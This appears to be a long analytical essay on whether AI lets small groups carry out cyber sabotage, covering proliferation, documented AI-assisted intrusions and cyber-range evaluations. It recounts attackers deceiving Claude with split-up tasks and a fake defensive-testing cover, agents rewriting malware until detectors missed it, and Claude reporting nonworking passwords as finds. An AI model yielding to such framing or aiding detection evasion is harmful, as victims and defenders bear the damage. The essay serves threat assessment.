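### How a state's weapon could reach others

Dubber and Lazar expect states to build autonomous cyberweapons first, because it is useful to be able to threaten a rival's electricity, fuel or water. A government might also want a system that would retaliate even if an enemy had killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. Such a system would appeal especially to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons.

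The weapon could then escape its owner's control. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, and other attackers soon used them, including the North Korean hackers behind the 2017 WannaCry attack. Dubber and Lazar argue that someone could rebuild an autonomous weapon from the model's parameters alone. A state that wants to deny involvement might also give its weapon to a proxy, which might use it carelessly or for its own purposes. Eventually a private group might build its own.

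They also answer the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile to work. Computer networks follow well-specified rules, so an agent in a network has less to interpret than a robot on a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya were a few hundred kilobytes each and couldn't adapt, yet together they caused more than $14 billion in damage. This is a good reply for attackers who want indiscriminate damage, but a weaker one for precise sabotage, since neither worm gave its makers much control over what happened next.

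### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike shows how a professional hacking tool can become common. It helps security specialists imitate real intruders when companies hire them to find weaknesses in their networks. Its developer, Fortra, sells it only to legitimate customers, but attackers stole older versions and distributed cracked copies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%*. SecurityWeek reported that both criminals and state-sponsored groups used them. Mandiant, a security company, found Cobalt Strike in 28 per cent of intrusions in 2021.

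Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reports that Paul Foster of Britain's National Crime Agency said illegal copies of the software made damaging attacks easier for criminals with "little or no technical expertise". If he is right, the software contained enough of the specialists' expertise that the criminals didn't have to learn it themselves.

In 2024, after a three-year investigation, police forces and companies flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries linked to illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, and service providers took down 593 of them, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike*. Fortra later announced that the number of unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80 per cent in about two years. The crackdown may not explain all of that fall, since the tool's share of intrusions in Mandiant's figures had already dropped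 to about 15 per cent in 2022, and some attackers may have switched to other tools.

Investigators could find these copies because the attackers controlled them through servers on the internet. A model file on a criminal's own hardware needs no such server, although an attack that uses it still has to reach the victim. The precedent also partly supports the states-only view, because Cobalt Strike gave criminals a tool that state hackers used but didn't give them a state's knowledge of its targets or its protection from arrest.

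### A possible timetable

Analysts who study highly autonomous cyber-capable agents have sketched how these systems might spread once somebody builds the first one.

| Time | Who could use such agents | Cost | What would still hold users back |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the first agents work | The United States and China | Tens of millions of dollars | The need for highly specialised knowledge and many advanced chips |
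| 1 to 3 years later | Other states, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, and perhaps organised criminals | Lower, but still considerable | The expense of running the agents, even if open-weight models or leaked software make them easier to build |
| 3 to 7 years after the first | Most technically skilled individuals | A few thousand dollars for computing | The need for some expertise, and defenders who have adapted to older agents |

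The analysts describe the stages and dates as illustrative, not predictive, and say the subject needs more research. Their rough guess, which they call naive, is that the first agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. Adding the two ranges would put basic versions within reach of skilled individuals between 2031 and 2037. The guess assumes that AI's ability to do longer software and hacking tasks keeps doubling every seven or eight months, so faster progress would bring the dates forward.

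The first step could also come late or never happen. If Washington and Beijing expected to have these agents to themselves for only a few months, they might decide that tens of millions of dollars was too much. They might also find early agents too unreliable to release, or prefer narrower tools that their own hackers could direct. A private group would then have no finished state system to copy, although it could still use the same general-purpose models.

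Not every user would have an equally capable agent. A person who acquires in 2035 roughly what a state had in 2029 would be attacking networks whose owners have had six years to prepare. Well-run companies would probably have fixed the flaws the old agent could exploit, but many other organisations would not.

### What American and Chinese analysts expect

Chan's essay opened an exchange among members of a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. He worries about "malicious uplift", the added ability AI gives people who want to do harm. Hundreds or thousands of AI agents could look for weaknesses in parallel and write new code as they went, so a small group might attack a large bank or electricity company in a way that is hard to stop. Chan thinks small groups without expertise may now have access to abilities once limited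 to sophisticated militaries.

The other three participants largely agree with him. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear weapons easier to control. Zheng Lefeng, from the Chinese delegation, explains that governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling scarce materials and supervising the institutions that handled them. She sees no equivalent for AI, which is cheap to use, easy to copy and already widely used in commerce.

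This is in slight tension with the participants' shared view that the United States and China have most of the leading models and the most powerful computing clusters. Both can be true if training stays concentrated while use spreads. A government could then supervise the handful of companies that build the best models and still know very little about the people who run copies of older ones.

Qi Haotian, also from the Chinese side, gives the most careful account. He argues that the worst risks arise when several factors combine, including the added capability AI provides, the speed and scale of the harm, the difficulty of attribution, and weak policing across borders. He also doubts that states and private groups are separate categories, because models, data, staff and cloud services move between them. In his view, a moderately capable group in a badly governed place may be more dangerous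 than a better-equipped one under close supervision.

None of the four describes a case in which a small group has used AI for serious sabotage. Chan's figure of a few hundred dollars covers only the use of a model, not the other costs of an attack. The exchange is better evidence of what specialists in both countries fear than of what small groups can do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly warns that AI could spread the expertise behind attacks like Stuxnet to "rogue actors". The term covers both terrorist groups and small pariah states, so some of these actors are governments. The comparison with Stuxnet is also overstated, because the code was only part of what that attack required.

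Their other argument is more persuasive. Infrastructure operators often leave known flaws unfixed for years because the equipment has to run without interruption, depends on old software, or came from a supplier that has gone out of business. An attacker who can search automatically for such flaws doesn't need to match the makers of Stuxnet.

### Poorly defended organisations

A small group's prospects depend heavily on how well its targets defend themselves. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install fixes slowly. They are common. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides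 a password.

Most of these organisations have escaped serious harm because attacking them wasn't worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone assume that a criminal attacks only if the expected return exceeds the cost. Until recently, an attack needed skilled people at most stages, and there were far fewer of them than vulnerable companies. Many of these people could earn a comfortable living in the software industry, and the rest had to consider the risk of prison.

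AI could change each part of that calculation. It reduces the labour each attack requires and lets less skilled people try. It may also make attackers harder to identify, since investigators look for habits, reused code and working hours, and an AI agent needn't reveal those of its operator. A company that was too small to be worth attacking could become a target even though nothing about it had changed.

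Large organisations can also be slow to fix known flaws. An audit of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, found eight deficiencies in how it handled updates. Years later, in March 2017, the company received a warning about a serious flaw in software it used. It updated most of its systems but missed an old web application. In May, attackers whom the United States identified as Chinese state hackers got in through that application. They stole records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion.

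Victims of the WannaCry attack could have protected themselves with a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. The attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, although its makers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. The WannaCry and Equifax attacks both came from states, so they don't prove that a small group could do the same, but both exploited ordinary flaws that were already public knowledge.

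Better defensive technology won't necessarily help these organisations. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that when both sides invest little, more investment tends to help the attacker, who is likely to find a flaw that the defender has missed. When both invest heavily, it tends to help the defender, because a fixed system contains a finite number of flaws and the defender may find them all. A leading technology company can hope to invest that heavily, but a regional hospital probably can't. If AI makes attackers more productive while the hospital's budget stays the same, the hospital becomes more vulnerable.

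Neglected organisations can also put others at risk. If a local utility fails, hospitals and factories may lose power or water. Free software maintained by one volunteer may run inside thousands of better-protected companies. A small group that knew which weak organisation others depended on could therefore do wide damage without defeating a strong defender.

### Skill, defence and money

A good tool doesn't guarantee a successful operation, and evidence from the criminal underground supports the sceptics. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026) examined how criminals have taken up AI and found no widespread disruption of the market for technical skill. Up to the end of 2025, AI mainly helped people who already knew how to program, and beginners did better with ready-made scripts. In 2026 many criminals adopted "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI model writes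 it, but only the skilled ones used it effectively.

This is evidence against the claim that AI already turns novices into capable hackers. It is weaker evidence about agents that run an attack themselves, because people using coding assistants must still decide what to build and notice when it doesn't work. AI could still help a competent criminal group do the work of a much larger one. That may be the change that matters for a group already operating at OC3, the level of well-known criminal gangs on RAND's scale.

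*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* also suggests an indirect route. If AI causes layoffs and a poor job market, legitimate programmers may turn to fraud and cybercrime. Fewer of them would then have the lucrative jobs that Murphy and Stone credit with keeping skilled people honest.

Defenders get the tools too, and some have an advantage, because the companies that train the best models can use them to find flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the SQLite developers fixed the flaw before release. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable agents more easily than defenders can. If an attacker's agent fails, the attacker tries another target. If a defender's agent makes a bad change to a hospital's network, it may cause the outage it was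 meant to prevent.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking how to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than asking whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A single answer to the second question would also be misleading, because AI could make Google safer and a rural water company less safe in the same year.

Most criminals want money rather than destruction, and they may avoid very damaging attacks for fear of provoking a government. Murphy and Stone doubt this restraint will last, because as attacks get cheaper, more people will attempt them, and a large, disorganised crowd can't easily agree to hold back. Attackers also misjudge the consequences, as the Colonial Pipeline gang apparently did. These arguments explain how extortion could cause more accidental harm, but they don't show that anyone will choose sabotage.

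The case relies on a few of the people who gain the ability wanting to cause destruction. Suppose, for illustration, that one capable person in a thousand wants to do so for its own sake. If a hundred people in the world have the ability, probably none of them wants this, but if a hundred thousand have it, about a hundred do. The proportion might also rise as the ability spreads. Learning to hack at a high level has usually taken years and led to well-paid work, and a tool that removes the need for training would give the ability to people with less to lose.

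### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree about how much of an organisation AI can replace. Agents would relieve a shortage of skilled people, but it is less clear that they could coordinate a long operation. Break-ins that take an afternoon are weak evidence that they could. We would learn more by finding out whether agents can run a campaign for months, notice their mistakes and recover from them with only a few people in charge.

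They also differ on whether hands-on knowledge of machinery will remain a barrier. If it does, private groups may become able to destroy data widely, but equipment only with help from an employee who knows the plant.

Researchers can estimate the length of the lead partly by measuring how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones and how quickly running costs fall. A lead of several years would give defenders time to find and repair the flaws that the first agents exploit, but a few months would be too short, at least for organisations that already take longer than that to install an ordinary update. Good security at the leading companies would lengthen the lead, but it could end if someone stole one of their models and leaked it publicly.

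Both sides can agree that strong companies will probably be able to defend themselves. They disagree about whether protection will reach hospitals, small utilities and volunteer software projects before capable attackers do. That depends less on the quality of the defensive tools than on whether somebody pays to install them and whether old equipment can be patched.

Motive is the hardest of these disagreements to settle in advance. If no private group carries out serious sabotage in the next few years, that could be because none is able to or because none wants to. Observers could tell which only once many groups clearly had the ability, and by then it would be too late to keep it from them.

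## What attackers have done with AI so far

By December 2026, attackers had used AI to spy and steal on a large scale, and one had used it to look for a way into a water company's control systems. No private group is publicly known to have carried out serious sabotage with AI's help. The most destructive attacks in the table below hit industrial refrigeration. Investigators blame Iran for them, but nobody has established that AI made them possible.

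The table covers seven of the best-documented cases. It leaves out break-ins by AI agents that were undergoing tests, because no attacker directed those.

| Case | Who was responsible | What AI did | What people did | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on about 30 organisations, disclosed November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group (high confidence) | 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work | Chose targets, built the system, approved the main steps | Stolen data from a few of the targets |
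| Mexican government bodies and a Monterrey water utility, December 2025 to February 2026 | Unknown | Wrote and ran most of the tools, and found a possible route to the control systems | Started the intrusion and set the tasks | Stolen government and civilian records; no sign of access to the control systems |
| Exploit for an unknown software flaw, disclosed May 2026 | Criminals, with no reported state link | Helped find and exploit the flaw (high confidence) | Planned a mass attack | Possibly none |
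| Israeli food plant, May 2026 | Iranian military hackers (the firm that responded is confident) | Possibly worked out the freezer controls | Unknown | Ruined compressors, spoiled food, more than a week's stoppage |
| Spying on Ukraine and its partners, disclosed September 2026 | A group with links to the Russian state | Rebuilt malware, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Chose targets and adjusted the AI's instructions | Stolen email, identity records and drone software |
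| Data theft and extortion, disclosed September 2026 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in at least one theft | Chose victims and demanded payment | Stolen data from thousands of organisations |
| French food businesses, October 2026 | Iran's Revolutionary Guards (formal French accusation) | Not established | Unknown | About 700 sites targeted, at least 15 fires, perhaps tens of millions of euros in losses |

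### Spies who delegated the work

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed the Chinese campaign in November 2025. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the system they built around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People chose the targets. The agent then surveyed each network, looked for flaws and tested them, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine, sorted the stolen data and wrote notes for whoever took over. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

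Claude is trained to refuse such requests, so the attackers had to deceive it. According to Anthropic, they split the job into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it worked for a security company running defensive tests.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure doesn't account for difficulty, and the decisions people kept for themselves may have been the hard part. Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check its results. A spy who acts on a false report mostly loses time, but a saboteur who does so may trigger a shutdown and give the operation away, as the TRITON attackers did by mistake.

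A Russian group instead automated the work of keeping its malware hidden. Spies normally use a tool until security companies learn to recognise it, then have to build another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its tools. When one of the products did, the agents rewrote the tool and retested it until the product missed it. People stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government or its drone suppliers. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers whom Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

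Long operations need a large staff partly to replace tools that defenders have recognised, and AI can evidently do much of that work. But defenders may still notice a rewritten tool by what it does once inside, so the Russian system solves only part of the problem of staying unnoticed for months.

### Criminals with the same tools

The method Anthropic saw in the Chinese campaign has since spread to every class of attacker it has investigated, including state spies, extortionists and a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI models. Anyone can download agent frameworks, such as PentAGI, that do much of the same work.

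The extortionists were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers used one developer's stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

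They also stole victims' access keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI company's records for those weeks would presumably have listed the victim as the customer. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If that was true, criminals stealing data for profit had also reached equipment that a saboteur would want.

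The spread took less than a year. The illustrative timetable for highly autonomous agents allows one to three years before anyone besides the United States and China has them, but those agents would run campaigns for months, and these thefts took hours or days. The criminals also used the same commercial product as the Chinese group, so they didn't have to copy a weapon. Anyone who can open or steal an account may get a new commercial model about as soon as an intelligence service does, so a state's lead would have to come from other resources.

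Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals, so investigators can no longer judge who is behind an attack by how sophisticated it looks. The evidence for this is good for theft, but sabotage requires more than labour and tools. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable rather than typical. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, the study of the criminal underground, found that only skilled criminals used AI-written code effectively. Both findings can be true if the most skilled criminals have gained the most from AI.

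According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several prominent criminal actors planned to break into many systems through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw let an attacker get past two-factor authentication in a popular tool for administering computers. Google told the maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

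Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, though it doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini. Google based this on the style of the code, which had unusually full explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The style is decent evidence that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the program. Google adds that the flaw was a contradiction in the software's logic, a kind of flaw that language models can spot more easily than older scanning tools can.

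The exploit was also less powerful than the tools that spread NotPetya, because the attacker needed a valid password first. Most criminals have little reason to look for zero-days. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports that Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, told the *Financial Times* that criminals can get in for free by phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords. Some state hackers use AI for phishing too. Gupta, in *Iranian are weaponizing ChatGPT and Gemini for cyberattacks*, relays reports that Iranians use Western models to write convincing messages in Hebrew and Arabic.

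### The water utility in Monterrey

An attack in Mexico came closest to giving a possibly private attacker control of infrastructure. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker broke into several government organisations and stole a vast quantity of official and civilian records. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine the files about a water and drainage utility in Monterrey.

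Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker had Claude plan the intrusion and produce the tools, and had OpenAI's GPT models analyse the collected data and write it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines in 49 modules, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. A separate system for controlling the compromised machines went from basic to professional within two days.

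In January the attacker got into the utility's office network and asked Claude to survey it. Although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, Claude found a server connecting the office network to the industrial systems, worked out its purpose, and classified it as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

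The techniques were already public, and in Dragos's view current models don't give attackers any new abilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos hasn't seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. A password that Claude couldn't guess was enough to protect the utility. If the attacker had got past it, they would still have had to learn to operate the equipment, as Sandworm did in Ukraine.

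Still, the case weakens the argument that attackers need to know a lot about their target beforehand, since this attacker apparently knew little about control systems until the model identified one. It also makes motive harder to judge, because someone who broke in to steal records ended up trying to reach a city's water systems after the model singled them out. AI may therefore show thieves opportunities for sabotage they weren't looking for, although they would still have to want to take them.

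Dragos found no overlap with any group it already tracked. If a state was responsible, the case shows much less about what small groups can do.

### Refrigeration

Attackers destroyed equipment at a large food plant in Israel in May 2026. According to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, they planted malware to wipe office computers, made printers print threatening messages, and changed the settings of the industrial freezers until the compressors burned out. The plant stopped for more than a week while engineers waited for parts. Omri Segev Moyal runs Profero, the security firm that responded. He is confident that the attackers were Iranian military hackers who call themselves Cyber Isnaad Front.

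Ruined compressors count as permanent physical destruction. Unlike Stuxnet's makers, these attackers apparently practised on the victim's own machines. Moyal says they began with simple changes, then tried different combinations of settings until a compressor failed. This works only if nobody intervenes and no mechanical safeguard protects the machine. The attackers worked at night and had switched off the alerts. At a well-guarded plant, the first failed attempt might have exposed them.

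Moyal thinks AI helped, because the attackers learned the system very quickly and tried more settings than a person could have. The number of settings proves little, since an ordinary script can also try them quickly. The quick learning suggests AI more strongly, but it is still one responder's inference.

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers overrode the temperature controls of commercial refrigerators across France. The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*, a Reuters report, gives the official count of 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires. Most of the sites were supermarkets, but others included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. Some units reached 50°C during about six hours of disruption, according to Outlook India's *France-Iran Cyberattack*. One supermarket owner estimated that losses could total tens of millions of euros nationwide.

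France formally accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards in November and named a cyber unit, Shahid Kaveh. French agencies had traced the digital infrastructure behind the attacks, matched the method to the unit's earlier operations, and found traces of Farsi. They said the unit hid behind supposedly independent activist groups, including CyberAv3ngers and Cyber Isnaad Front. Anyone who believed these groups were independent would have taken the attack for sabotage by a small private group. The Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) adds that the same hackers caused moderate disruption at several small hydroelectric sites. The French accusation doesn't cover a second wave of refrigeration attacks in early November, which affected businesses in at least 11 countries and sites of the French blood service.

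Investigators have not established whether AI played any part in the refrigeration attacks in France. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) describes evidence that CyberAv3ngers had at least prepared to use it. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, found signs that the hackers had set up LiteLLM, a tool that gives access to many AI models through one interface. Machines that probably belonged to them had also communicated with servers hosting Claude. But Recorded Future hasn't connected these systems to the attacks. The group has been interested in AI since at least 2024, when OpenAI banned accounts linked to Iranian hackers who had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment.

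The attackers may not have needed AI. Security experts told Reuters that the French attack looked easy, and the company behind many of the affected units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. Industrial equipment left open to the internet is an old weakness. *Iran-linked hackers have disrupted multiple US industrial sites* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported in April that hackers had exploited it at American oil, gas and water sites, forcing some to switch to manual operation. Iran had been at war with the United States and Israel since February, and Sabin reports that such conflicts are driving the rise in industrial hacking more than AI is.

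The French attack is therefore weak evidence that only states could carry out sabotage. A state did it, but a competent criminal group could probably have used the same method. On RAND's scale, the attack may well rank below OC4, the first level that needs a state's resources. It fits better with the narrower claim that states have so far been more willing to carry out such attacks.

AI could make the next attack of this kind easier to prepare. Claroty, a company that secures industrial equipment, used AI to recreate six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment, the make that the attackers had hit, in 28 minutes for about $6. This was a demonstration rather than an attack, and the researchers could check the model's answer against the earlier research. An attacker facing unfamiliar equipment might have to test the answer on a real machine. Even so, the scarcity of industrial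 knowledge now seems to be a weaker barrier to attacks, at least on common equipment.

### Counts and forecasts

Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, counts attacks in which criminals steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. It recorded about 1,500 in 2020, 7,100 in 2025, and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Antena 3. Some of the 2026 attackers may have used AI tools, but Charl van der Walt, Orange's head of security research, says none of the attacks was automated and led by AI.

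If the rest of 2026 continued at the same pace, the year's total would be about 10,000, or 41 per cent more than in 2025. The average increase over the previous five years was about 36 per cent a year, so AI hasn't obviously changed the trend. Most of the growth up to 2025 came from new groups. The number of groups rose from 33 to 114, while attacks per group rose by only a little over a third. Van der Walt attributes the growth to the spread of digital business, more professional criminals and cryptocurrency, which makes ransoms easier to collect.

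His finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of a theft in which agents did nearly all the work. Part of the difference is in the definition, since people still chose the victims and demanded the money. The companies also have different evidence, because Anthropic can see what attackers asked Claude to do, whereas Orange studies attacks from outside, where an agent's commands may look much like a person's.

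Standard ways of classifying attacks also show little about the role AI played. Anthropic reported 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which fitted the categories of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. But ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that directs an entire attack or changes plan without a person's involvement, so an attack run by an agent can look identical in the statistics to one run by a team of people.

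In its annual report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye. The centre also considers it highly likely that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in their cyber operations. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" usually means a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

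The ransomware forecast could come true without any sabotage, because an extortion attempt would count even if it shut nothing down. "AI-powered malware" is also an easy standard to meet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already reported attackers using malware that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran. The forecast doesn't specify whether the attackers will be criminals or a state.

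Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, goes further. He thinks criminal groups and proxies can now get capabilities that only intelligence services and militaries used to have, and he expects attacks on industrial systems to kill people, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which cites the same *Financial Times* article. He especially worries that a group like Sandworm could train a model on what it learned from attacking Ukraine's power grid and use it to mount larger attacks. That would make the most experienced states more dangerous first, and others would benefit only if the model or the data leaked.

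Ciaran Martin, who used to run the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the worst reasonable scenario is an accident. He imagines an attack with an AI component that gets out of control and spreads through vulnerable systems around the world, like a faster WannaCry or NotPetya. Whoever released it might not intend most of the damage, so their motives would be a poor guide to how much harm they could do.

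### What public cases miss

The evidence that AI mattered is strongest for spying and theft. Sabotage starts in much the same way, so these cases show that AI can help with its early stages. We can learn much less from them about whether AI can handle machinery in a working plant. The refrigeration attacks involved machinery, but the evidence that AI played a role in them is weak.

A successful covert operation may never become public. Hutchins suspects that the leading states are stockpiling their best zero-day exploits, and notes that outsiders see only what those states use. If an agent quietly corrupted a rival's research data, the victim might blame its own mistakes, as Iran at first did with Stuxnet. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence about what states can do. But if a private group had wiped thousands of companies' records, the victims would have noticed, even if they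 couldn't tell whether AI had helped.

The companies that publish most of the cases see only part of what happens. Anthropic can monitor Claude, but it can't see an attacker who uses a competitor's model or runs an open-weight one privately. Dragos could describe the Monterrey intrusion in detail only because Gambit had recovered the attacker's files. For the period its September report covers, Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That could mean its safeguards worked or that it missed some misuse.

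These companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. An AI developer that reports a dramatic attack advertises its model's power and its own vigilance, and security firms sell protection against the threats they describe. Dragos is more credible because it played down its own case, even though a company that defends industrial systems had more to gain from raising alarm.

Real attacks also lack a comparison group. Anthropic tries to estimate uplift by judging how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, but nobody can rerun the Monterrey intrusion with the same attacker and no Claude. Researchers can make that comparison in controlled experiments, where some people attempt a task with AI and others without it.

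## What AI systems can do in tests, and how fast that becomes cheap

Most tests of AI hacking give an AI agent a simulated network and record how far it gets on its own. This measures the agent's skill, but not how much a particular attacker would gain from using it. Unlike in public cases, testers can see every command the agent issues and can set the same attack for each new model, so they can tell how fast models are improving and how soon the cheaper ones catch up.

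### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a practice network called The Last Ones. It imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. An AI agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must survey the network, exploit weak points, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software operates.

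The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That is far more text than a model can work with at once, so the software around it condenses earlier work.

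Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its first result as two in ten attempts, and AISI later reported three in ten. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six in ten, doubling the score within weeks without a new model release.

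In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights, so anyone with the hardware can now run it.

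| Model | Type | Full completions | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | Step 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 3 of 10 | Step 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | None | Step 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1 of 10 | Step 17 |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | Closed | 6 or 7 of 10 | Step 28.5 |

These scores probably understate what the models could do with more tokens, because AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

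AISI also tests models on shorter tasks. It estimates the longest task each model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is less than threefold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The illustrative timetable for highly autonomous agents assumed the slower rate.

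Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't say by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are too short for AISI to find its limit or to tell how reliable it would be over a week.

A rough calculation suggests why reliability matters in a long campaign. Suppose all 32 steps of the range were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt. A model that finishes the range six times in ten would then succeed at each step about 98.4 per cent of the time, and would finish 320 such steps only about six times in a thousand. That is too pessimistic, since agents can go back and try something else. But an agent that can do 20 hours of expert work may still be a long way from running a campaign for months.

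### What the ranges leave out

AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's first success only that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network if somebody had already given it access. The test range has no security staff monitoring for intruders and no software that blocks them, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Experts also deliberately built an attack route into the range. An attacker in a real network doesn't know whether such a route exists and may spend weeks searching before finding that there isn't one.

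The missing defenders matter more for sabotage than for a quick theft, because a thief who sets off an alarm may already have the files, while a saboteur preparing for months needs nobody to respond to it. Irregular, a security company, tested the ability to avoid detection separately when it examined GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on long, multi-stage attacks rose to 59 per cent, from 27 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that tested evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51. The evasion tasks belong to a set of only 22, so this is only weak evidence that AI's ability to break in is improving faster than its ability to go unnoticed.

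Irregular also gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and found several zero-days, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports stronger results from tests by the company's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break into it, without advice. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started with limited access to a hardened operating system and took full control within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cyber capability at which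 the company requires its strictest safeguards.

The two sets of results are compatible, because "hardened" covers a wide range and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. But neither of OpenAI's successes is an elite exploit like the one that spread NotPetya. A browser attack normally needs the victim to open something, and the operating-system attack needs an intruder who is already inside. Astra supplied difficult components of an attack, but somebody would still have to choose a target, deliver them and decide what to break.

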